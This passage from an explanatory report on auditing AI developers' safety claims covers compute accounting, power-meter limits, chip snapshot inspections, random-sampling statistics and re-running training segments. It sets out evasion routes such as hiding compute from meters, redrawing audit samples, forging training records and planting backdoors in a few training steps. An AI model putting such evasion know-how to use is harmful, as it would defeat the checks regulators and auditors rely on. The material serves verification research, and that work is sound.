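The inputs to the formula should come from someone other than Alder. A cloud provider has allocation logs, billing records and sometimes measurements of utilisation or power draw. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that providers would probably need to share information, since a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them. If Alder owns its chips, the auditor can turn to the manufacturer's sales records or a chip registry, which lists each chip's identifier and current owner. Marking the chips doesn't require advanced technology. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs.

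*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include monitoring of power consumption, but only two include financial intelligence and only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. Both of these deserve more attention, at least for safety attestations, because compute accounting is nearly useless for finding missing tests. Suppose Alder's model uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which takes about 200 billion operations. A test with a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would then take 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or a little over three minutes of one chip's peak output, which nobody would notice in a month's accounts for 1,000 chips.

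Other records might reveal the four missing runs. If Alder paid outside experts to grade the answers, their invoices would show five rounds of grading. Staff records would show who worked on the evaluation team that month, and the auditor could interview those people separately. If a script did all the grading, though, an employee who remembers the other runs may be the only source, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters.

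### How much a power meter can rule out

Electricity meters could provide a check on compute, because every operation uses energy and the meters can sit outside the developer's machines. Harack and colleagues think even coarse power data could help reveal undeclared data centres. But they add that even detailed power data from inside a data centre doesn't reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing.

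Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much extra work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else. Kimpson and colleagues derive an upper bound on the hidden work, *β*, as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran declared work the whole time. It is the smaller of two quantities:

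- the energy limit, [*h*(*r*<sub>hi</sub> − *r*<sub>lo</sub>) + *o*] / *r*<sub>cov</sub>
- the capacity limit, (1 − *h*)*γ*

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, *r*<sub>hi</sub> and *r*<sub>lo</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation uses, *r*<sub>cov</sub> is the least energy a hidden one uses, *o* is the uncertainty about overheads such as idle power (spread over the machine's capacity), and *γ* is how many times faster the hidden format runs. On an Nvidia A100 chip, declared operations in a 16-bit format use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, hidden operations in an 8-bit format use at least 0.51, *o* is about 0.13, and *γ* is 2. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work exceeding what the machine could do in the entire period at its declared format.

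That figure assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible. So Kimpson and colleagues also built an actual attack. They paired an honest run on data that takes a lot of energy to process with a cheating run that did the same declared work on data that takes less. They then added hidden work to the cheating run until both runs used the same amount of energy. The hidden work used up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

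More information lowers the bound. If the verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware to measure its energy use, and can also observe the chip's clock speed, *β* falls to 0.34. Without the clock speed, which no deployable method can yet observe, *β* stays near 1. Assuming that the hidden work resembles real language-model computation lowers *β* to 0.071, and ruling out the idle power of a cold chip lowers it to 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues obtained all these numbers in a laboratory on one type of chip, reading the energy from the chip's own counter.

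They also assume that the declared work really ran, which clause (a) of Alder's attestation leaves in doubt. A meter could show that Alder had not run all 10,000 steps if it recorded too little energy for them, even at the lowest energy use per step. But Alder could make up the difference by running something else.

### Sampling chips for traces of training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips themselves keep records that inspectors could sample to detect undeclared training runs above an agreed size. The Chinchilla in the title is a DeepMind language model.

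A chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The software would keep a hash of the copy on the chip or send the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. The owner would also store a record of every training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check them for tampering, read the hashes and ask the owner which training run produced each one.

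To catch at least one chip from a forbidden run with probability *p*, inspectors need to check *s* chips in every monitoring period, where

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × *T*<sub>m</sub>/*T*

and *q* = (*H*/*aTC*) × (1 − exp(−*fT*<sub>m</sub>)).

The formula depends on *q*, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. For that to happen, the inspected chip must have taken part in the run and saved a snapshot. If a chip performs *a* operations a day, a run of *H* operations lasting *T* days needs at least *H*/*aT* chips, so a chip chosen at random from the owner's *C* chips took part with probability *H*/*aTC*. If chips save *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance of at least one in a monitoring period of *T*<sub>m</sub> days is 1 − exp(−*fT*<sub>m</sub>). Multiplying these two probabilities gives *q*. The chance that *s* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>, and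 inspectors get *T*/*T*<sub>m</sub> rounds of *s* inspections.

A training run the size of GPT-3's, 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, would take about 121 Nvidia H100 chips 30 days. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 0.12% chance of having taken part. At a rate of one snapshot every ten days, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one after 30 days. For a 90% chance of detecting the run, inspectors must check about 2,000 chips a month, or 24,300 a year. Larger runs use more chips, so they require far fewer checks. A run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs fewer than 800 a year, and one of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> needs at most 60.

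Owners could collude, each lending a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the current stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and doubling the pool roughly doubles the work if nothing else changes.

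The formula rests on some demanding assumptions:

- Inspectors know about every chip the developer owns.
- The snapshot software can't be disabled without leaving visible damage.
- The developer can't concoct a false training record that leads to the same weights. Shavit leaves this as an open problem.
- The run reaches twice the agreed size. A snapshot from the first *H* operations proves nothing, since the developer might have stopped there.

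Shavit would also exempt some chips, because nobody has a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. And the scheme isn't meant for small jobs such as fine-tuning an existing model. It might reveal that Alder had secretly trained a second large model, but it would probably miss a short fine-tuning run that removed the first model's refusals.

### What later work added and what exists

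Harack and colleagues say Shavit's scheme was the main inspiration for much of their report, but they don't rely on it, because the snapshot hardware isn't available. They think new features on AI chips would take years to spread, since manufacturers have to design them and then replace the chips already in use. Equipment placed beside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work.

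One of their two main designs uses the sealed-hardware features of recent chips, and the other puts the record-keeping into the network. In the network design, special equipment would save a full copy of passing data for the developer and send a stream of commitments to the verifier. Later, the developer would reveal the data inside a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected, where software would compare it with the commitments and test it against the rules. Neither side would see the other's secrets. Shavit's inspectors get a few random snapshots, but this record would cover everything that crossed the monitored connections, so leaving a job out would be much harder.

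Recording all the traffic between chips is impractical because there is too much of it, so Harack and colleagues propose recording it at the edges of large groups of chips. They leave open whether existing high-speed network equipment could do this in a way that rival states would trust, and they warn that a developer might still hide information in the parts of a message that look like noise. They conclude that compliance with rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

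Newer work has filled in parts of this plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on the network approach with a method for producing raw evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster. Other methods would still have to check whether the recorded work was correct and followed the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the analysis of trade data as possible now and chip registries as feasible in the near term, but calls counting operations on the chip the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that relying on a chip's own readings requires tamper-resistant hardware and trustworthy monitoring software that do not yet exist.

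Even once finished, the equipment would cover only the chips that carry it. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the effectiveness of such monitoring depends on how much of the total chip stock it covers, and coverage is currently poor. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the GPT-3-sized training run in Shavit's example needs only 121 chips.

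## How many random checks are enough

Suppose Alder's log is complete and the auditor has time to check only some of its entries. A random sample of a few hundred entries will almost certainly expose a developer that faked a tenth of the log, however long the log is. But it will probably miss a single faked entry in a long log, and that entry could be the one that matters for safety.

### From one draw to many

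Let *s* be the share of entries that are false and *k* the number that the auditor draws at random. One draw lands on a true entry with probability 1 − *s*. If the log is so long that removing a few entries hardly changes the share, all *k* draws land on true entries with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>

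The deceptive Alder invented 6,000 of its 10,000 training steps, so *s* is 0.6. One draw catches it 60% of the time, and four draws catch it 97% of the time. Rarer fakes take more work:

| Share of false entries | Draws for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the chance of catching at least one fake from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more draws, but catching fakes that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the log's length, so 299 draws work as well on 100 million entries as on 100,000.

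For shorter logs the formula is slightly pessimistic, because an auditor won't check the same entry twice and each true entry drawn leaves the false ones more concentrated. If *D* of *N* entries are false, the exact chance that *k* draws all miss is

(*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* + 1)

*ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, uses this version, provided that the set of false steps is fixed before the random draw. With 10 false entries among 1,000, the auditor needs 258 draws for a 95% chance of catching at least one, compared with 299 for a very long log with the same share of false entries. In Alder's 1,000-answer hazard test, 62 draws give the same chance of catching at least one of the 46 grades that Alder changed. But if only one entry in 1,000 is false, the chance of catching it in *k* draws is *k*/1,000,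 so the auditor needs 950 draws and might as well check all 1,000.

Some audit plans check a fixed percentage of entries rather than a fixed number. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculate in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that detection then depends mainly on how many entries are false. If ten entries are false, a 10% sample catches at least one of them 67% of the time in a set of 100 and 65% of the time in a set of 10,000. If only one entry is false, the sample catches it 10% of the time in a set of either size.

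### What a clean sample shows

If the auditor draws *n* random entries and finds nothing wrong, other entries in the log may still be false. If a share *s* of the log is false, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% once *s* exceeds roughly 3/*n* (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3). After 300 clean draws, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that under 1% of the entries are false. In a log of a million entries, nearly 10,000 could still be false.

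The 95% is how often the method would catch a worse log. It is not the chance that this particular log is fine, which also depends on how likely Alder was to cheat.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, sets a stricter standard. To conclude that an event happens in under 5% of runs, with only a 1% chance of error, it requires at least 90 runs without the event, and its audits were planned with 96. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 38% chance that the event would not appear in any of the 96 runs. The protocol's conclusion would then be correct, because 1% is below its 5% limit, but a reader who concluded that the event never happens would be wrong.

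If one of the 300 entries turns out to be false, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The formula treats a mistyped date the same as an invented training step, but for a safety attestation, how the entry came to be false probably matters more than the rise in the limit.

### Records too important to sample

A developer that wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, may need to tamper with only one short stretch of training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier using *SciCheck*, their scheme for spot-checking training runs, catches this only if the sample includes that stretch. Two of Alder's four clauses also concern single facts: the one release meeting and the match between the tested and deployed systems. An auditor should check such items every time and sample only records that exist in large numbers.

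Auditors call this stratified sampling when they divide the bulk records into groups and draw from each group separately. A plan for Alder might look like this:

| Group | Items | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval, match of tested and deployed model, match of tested and deployed filter | 3 | 3 | No item escapes through bad luck |
| Graded hazard-test answers | 1,000 | 258 | 95% chance of a hit if 10 are false |
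| Training steps | 10,000 | 294 | 95% chance of a hit if 100 are false |

The auditor makes 555 checks on 11,003 items. A single random sample of 555 from all the items would include the release approval only about 5% of the time.

Knowing where a particular kind of cheating would show up can also reduce the number of checks needed. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. Poisoned training data enters through the first layers. They calculate that an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples would affect at least 22 of the blocks covering those layers, so checking a random 10% of those blocks catches it about 90% of the time. Checking 10% of all the blocks would catch it equally often, but would take eight times as many checks in a model with eight groups of layers.

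A developer that learns of such a preference can cheat somewhere else, so Jin and colleagues advise waiting until training is over before revealing which blocks to check. Keeping part of the sample fully random also helps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes combining random and targeted selection for a labor-intensive check, a meeting of up to about 90 minutes in which staff must explain a piece of largely AI-written research without AI help. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, which may exceed the budget, so auditors would also select projects with warning signs, such as code that no human seems to have reviewed. They could not excuse a project that had been selected at random.

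### How the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the list is complete, that the developer cannot predict the draws or repeat them until it gets a favourable sample, and that the auditor recognises any false entry drawn.

Missing entries make false records harder to detect, even if the auditor does everything else correctly. Suppose 10 of Alder's 1,000 records are false, but Alder leaves 5 of the false ones off the list. The same 258 draws now have a 78% chance of including a false record, instead of 95%. If all 10 are missing, no sample from the list can include them, and the auditor depends on the outside evidence described in the previous section.

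*Predictable draws* are worse, because a developer that knows the whole sample in advance passes every time. Partial leaks also help the developer. Nguyen and colleagues consider a verifier who draws a fixed number of segments and reveals them during training. After the last one is revealed, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones.

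Alder might also redraw the sample until it gets one it likes. If Alder draws the sample itself, nobody can tell how many times it tried, and if a single auditor draws it, outsiders have to trust that auditor. Karamuk and colleagues instead use a public randomness beacon. This is a network of organisations that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. Alder first sends a commitment covering all its records to several independent servers, which sign receipts for it. A number that the beacon publishes a few seconds later determines the sample, and anyone with the receipts can recompute the selection. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and too few of the beacon's operators collude to control it.

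Even then, Alder could commit to the same records several times, shuffling their order each time to get a different sample, and show the verifier only the most favorable one. Preparing a commitment to 100,000 records takes a laptop about a fifth of a second. If 10 of 1,000 records are false and the verifier samples 10%, Alder avoids detection 35% of the time with one attempt, but 88% of the time if it can secretly make five and choose among them. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the parties agree on a name for the audit beforehand. An honest server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the verifier asks the servers directly what they received, so abandoning an unfavorable sample counts as failing the audit. However, a genuine fault at one server also causes an honest developer to fail, and the rule doesn't help if the verifier accepts any name Alder proposes.

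Finally, the auditor may check a false entry and miss the error. If the auditor recognises a false entry with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *ds*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 1% of entries false and *d* at one half, 299 draws give a 78% chance of detection, and reaching 95% takes 598 draws. If the auditor grades hazard-test answers with the same buggy script that Alder used, *d* is zero for the errors the bug causes, and more draws won't reveal them.

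*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. The second figure assumes that the auditor has an independent 80% chance of recognising the deficiency each time they inspect that control. An auditor who reuses an inadequate checklist will miss the same deficiencies every year, so the real figure is probably lower.

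Partly false entries are particularly easy to miss. A verifier that re-runs training has to allow for rounding differences between chips, and Nguyen and colleagues found that one segment passed even though the last 15 of its 50 steps were fake. A stricter check risks flagging honest entries. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 299 draws, so the auditor needs a way to check again before accusing anyone.

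Alder might also refuse to produce an entry the auditor has drawn. Karamuk and colleagues would count that as a failed check, since otherwise refusing would be the easiest way to hide a false entry.

### What other fields ask for

There is nothing special about 95%. Elections, nuclear inspections and financial audits all use samples, and they settle on different levels of confidence.

In a risk-limiting election audit, officials compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the reported result. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) defines the risk limit as the largest probability that the audit fails to detect and correct a wrong outcome. Where officials can compare individual ballots with the machine's record of them, the limit cannot exceed 5% for statewide contests or 10% for countywide ones. The state chose 3% for 2025, according to the Colorado Secretary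 of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*. Virginia uses 10% and sampled only 1,878 ballots statewide for its 2024 US Senate race, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits*.

Colorado's procedure puts the commitment before the challenge. Counties upload a hashed list of their ballots by the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll ten-sided dice to produce a number of at least 20 digits, which determines the sample. If the sample is inconclusive, officials draw more ballots, up to a full hand count if necessary.

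The number of ballots an audit must check depends on the margin, because fewer errors can overturn a close result. In Georgia's 2020 presidential contest, the margin was 0.23%, and the required sample was over 1 million of the 5 million ballots. VotingWorks (2023), a non-profit that makes election software, explains that counting all 5 million was more efficient.

The same reasoning applies to Alder's hazard test, which has 1,000 answers. Alder reports 14 failures and claims a failure rate under 2%. The claim is false if there were really 20 failures, so Alder would need to hide only 6. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 6 altered grades, the auditor must regrade 393 answers. If Alder had reported 5 failures, it would have had to hide 15, and regrading 180 answers would be enough. So an attestation that only just meets its threshold needs a larger sample.

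Nuclear inspectors also begin with the smallest amount of cheating that matters. For plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency puts this at 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA safeguards glossary gives the sample size as

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

where *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the number of containers that a state would have to falsify to obtain the 8 kg. With 100 containers of 2 kg each, *D* is 4. Inspectors would need to measure 53 containers for a 95% chance of detection, or 16 for a 50% chance. The agency sets targets country by country, and the glossary mentions 50% as an example for fresh fuel.

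That 50% applies to "gross" defects, where most or all of the material is gone. The glossary also lists "partial" defects and "bias" defects, where only a small fraction is missing, and inspectors divide the sample among measurement methods suited to each. An auditor of training records could similarly use a quick check on many steps to find any that never ran and a slow, precise check on a few to find subtle changes.

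Financial auditors have no single figure for how many checks are enough. Under AS 2315, the US standard on audit sampling, auditors judge how much risk is acceptable based on how large an error would have to be to matter and what other evidence is available. They should also individually examine any item for which they can't justify taking a sampling risk. Alder's auditor should treat the release approval this way.

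### When cheating stops paying

An audit with a low chance of detection may still deter a developer if the penalty is large enough. Suppose Alder gains *G* from a false attestation that nobody detects and loses *P* if the auditor detects it, which happens with probability *p*. On average, cheating earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*. This is negative when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *P*)

If releasing a month early is worth $10 million to Alder and the penalty is $40 million, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection passes 20%. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the penalty needed for a given chance of detection. It has to be at least 9 times the gain if the chance is 10%, and 19 times if it is 5%. But if Alder can hide five attempts at the draw, a 10% chance falls to 0.001%, and the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. Preventing repeated draws is far more practical than imposing such a fine.

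A few random checks can be enough to deter cheating if the gain is spread evenly over many records. Suppose Alder would save $2 million by skipping all 10,000 training steps and a tenth of that by skipping a tenth of them, and the penalty is $100,000. If Alder fakes a small share *s* of the steps, it saves *s* × $2 million. The chance that *k* draws catch it is about *ks*, so the expected penalty is about *ks* × $100,000. With more than 20 draws, the expected penalty exceeds the saving, and faking a larger share only makes Alder worse off. By comparison, it takes 299 draws to detect fakes with 95% confidence when they make up 1% of the records. But if one false record among 1,000 brings the whole gain, deterrence takes more than 100 draws even when the penalty is 9 times the gain.

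These calculations assume that Alder knows its odds, cares only about the average outcome and can afford to pay. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it launches this month has little to lose from a fine that arrives next year. The managers who decide to cheat may also have left by then. A penalty has less effect on a developer that doesn't know its attestation is false, so the auditor still needs a sample large enough to detect honest errors.

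## Re-running parts of the training

Under clause (a), Alder claims that safety fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps on a named dataset. An auditor could repeat the whole run, but that would take about as much compute as the original, and the final weights would probably differ from Alder's even if Alder were honest. Re-running a few short stretches chosen at random takes less compute, and the results are easier to judge. Researchers have tried this on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method is good at detecting when claimed training never took place, but it can easily miss tampering confined to a few steps.

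### Checking one segment

In each training step, a program shows the model a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors on that batch. A part of the program called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. Anyone who starts from the same state with the same batch and settings should get almost exactly the same new weights.

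Suppose Alder divides its 10,000 steps into 200 segments of 50 steps. The check then works like this:

1. Before training, Alder commits to the starting model, the dataset, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments.
2. Alder saves a checkpoint at the start and after every segment, 201 in all. When training ends, it sends the auditor a commitment to all of them, such as the root of a Merkle tree.
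3. The auditor draws segments at random.
4. For each one, Alder hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the batches in between, and the auditor compares them with the commitments.
5. The auditor loads the first checkpoint, runs the 50 steps and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.

Besides the weights, a checkpoint in *ReplayAudit* includes the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the dataset. Leaving out any of these can change the training steps that follow.

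The auditor must also confirm that the first checkpoint is the declared starting model and the last is the finished model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as they describe it, doesn't link its segments in this way. A developer could therefore submit segments from an honest run together with a model from a different run.

Four draws, which almost always expose the deceptive Alder, now require re-running only 200 steps, or 2% of the total. If Alder had faked only a tenth of the segments, 95% confidence would require 29 draws, or re-running 1,450 steps.

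### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round nearly every result they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it still gets 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics chip may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and that different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Chips also differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, and in whether they treat numbers very close to zero as zero. Even the same random seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware.

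Each discrepancy is tiny, but it means the next step starts from slightly different weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the discrepancies can accumulate over a whole run until the model has different weights and behaves differently. When the auditor re-runs a segment, they accumulate over only 50 steps, because the auditor starts from Alder's own checkpoint.

The auditor still has to decide how large a difference to accept. Nguyen and colleagues measure it as

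*error* = (distance from the auditor's final weights to the recorded final weights) / (distance from the starting weights to the auditor's final weights)

The error is 0 if the re-run matches exactly, and 1 if Alder skipped the segment and recorded the same weights at both ends. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a model under the same settings, re-runs segments of that training and multiplies the largest error by ten. The tolerance is never lower than 0.0001.

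This works well if honest errors are small. But on one type of image network, the chip's calculations were so hard to reproduce that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if its recorded weights were wrong by most of the distance that training moved them.

*ReplayAudit* removes the tolerance by making the software do its arithmetic in a fixed way. On models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 steps that the researchers re-ran matched the original to the last bit. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with these records took 13% to 50% longer, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts.

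Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn also removed the need for matching chips. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single device, such as an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get identical results. Each step in the main stage took about 28 seconds, so one H100 working equally efficiently would need about 22 minutes per step and over three and a half years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. They want every step covered because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

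Their scheme works because they published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Alder is unlikely to publish all of that for a commercial model.

### From proof-of-learning to proof of training data

The method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which the developer records the model's weights during training, the data points behind each change, signatures of those data points, and the settings. A verifier can then use the record to re-run parts of the training. The scheme was originally meant to show that somebody had done the computing needed to train a model, for example in a dispute over who owns it.

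Later researchers found that they could forge such records with less computation than honest training requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports systemic weaknesses in the method. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), adequate fixes depend on a better understanding of how training works.

A safety attestation needs stronger protection against forgery than an ownership claim does. Someone trying to steal credit for a model gains little from a forgery that takes more computing power than honest training, but Alder might be willing to use that much to hide which data it trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore aimed to stop any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. Shavit had left this problem open in his chip-inspection scheme.

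Their first tool prevents the developer from choosing convenient initial weights or a convenient data order. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes those values together with a number of its choice to get a random seed, which determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, so a false dataset would no longer fit the saved checkpoints.

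The second tool uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just read. For a training example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues calculate

*memorisation*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the example, then fades. If Alder invented a checkpoint, or skipped much of the data it claims to have used, the rise in memorisation will be missing or too small. The verifier only has to run the model, not train it. Choi and colleagues estimate that testing 1% of the examples would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and found the same pattern in published models with up to a billion parameters.

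Re-running part of the training can reveal secret extra data, which memorisation tests can't do because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of a segment's data. The weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and a re-run ended measurably far from the recorded checkpoint. But the researchers warn that their tools would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and so could not yet detect backdoors. They also describe the tools as heuristics without proven guarantees.

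### What SciCheck caught

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck in November 2026 on three kinds of small neural network. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. The networks had between 100,000 and 500,000 parameters. The 2,700 training runs included honest ones and three kinds of cheating, each at strengths of 10%, 30% and 50%:

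- *Sign flipping:* at every step, the cheater reversed about that share of the gradient's entries, pushing those weights the wrong way.
- *Poisoned data:* the cheater corrupted that share of the training examples, for instance by labelling cats as dogs.
- *Fabrication:* the cheater skipped that share of the run and filled the gap with made-up records that resembled the genuine ones.

In SciCheck, the verifier first tries to spot cheating without re-running any of the developer's training. The verifier trains a reference model and uses it to build a statistical judge, a program that has learned what the gradients of honest training look like. The verifier then runs the judge on summary statistics that the developer reports for every batch.

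One of these statistics measures how much of the gradient points in a consistent direction. If a cheater flips a share *s* of the entries, it falls to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its honest value. Flipping 30% cuts it to 16%, which is easy to detect, but flipping 10% only cuts it to 64%. The check caught none of the 10% runs on two of the networks and 29% of them on the third.

The judge could not tell fabricated runs from honest ones. Given one of each, it rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two standard anomaly detectors did no better. Because the developer reports the statistics, it can also pass the judge by submitting statistics from a separate honest run.

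Re-running was much more effective. Nguyen and colleagues drew 10 segments of 50 steps from each run. Every run with flipped signs or poisoned data failed, because the cheating affected every segment. For fabricated runs, the results depended on how much the cheater had skipped:

| Share of the run fabricated | Passes predicted by the formula | Passes measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
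| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, all ten draws landed on genuine segments. In the other, the verifier drew the partly fabricated segment described in the previous section, but the segment's error of 0.58 was just under that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest cat-and-dog runs and no other honest runs. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier has to train the reference model. Re-running the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds. For the attacks in these tests, re-running alone was at least as accurate as both layers together, so the judge added a lot of computation without improving accuracy. Setting the tolerance still requires the reference model, but an auditor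 could do without it if training were bit-exact.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test records forged to pass re-execution, the kind of forgery that defeated proof-of-learning. Tampering with a single segment would also have had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being detected, depending on the length of the run.

Statistics may be more useful for deciding which steps to re-run. *ReplayAudit* draws most of its sample from steps where the reported loss or the size of the weight change looks unusual. When the cheating was a learning rate four times the declared one at five or ten steps, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with a uniform sample. But skipped updates didn't look unusual, and targeting unusual steps made the audit for them 38% slower. The researchers chose the sample sizes knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

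### A fingerprint at every step

In a full checkpoint, the weights and the optimizer's averages take 10 bytes per parameter in the number formats that Donaghy and colleagues use. If Alder's model has 8 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes 80 gigabytes and 201 of them take about 16 terabytes. Saving one after every step would let the auditor re-run single steps instead of segments of 50, but it would take 800 terabytes.

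*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this storage by recording a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions, which reduces each row of weights to a few numbers, and then hashes the results. Some changes to the weights leave these numbers the same, but with 20 directions, for example, such a change must alter at least 21 weights in any row it touches.

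The program also replays about 1% of the steps while the data it needs is still on the developer's machine. It chooses these steps using a hash that it computes only after recording both fingerprints, so the developer can't predict which steps will be checked. The verifier only checks the resulting record and doesn't have to re-run anything.

If each training step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a verifier has about a 95% chance of detecting undeclared data that affects 300 steps. If the data affects only 10 steps, the chance is about 10%. Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced training data, and report that they caught nearly every attack of a size that earlier work had found effective. However, they spread their changes evenly over the run, which makes the changes easier to catch than if they were concentrated in a few steps.

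The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest one on two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

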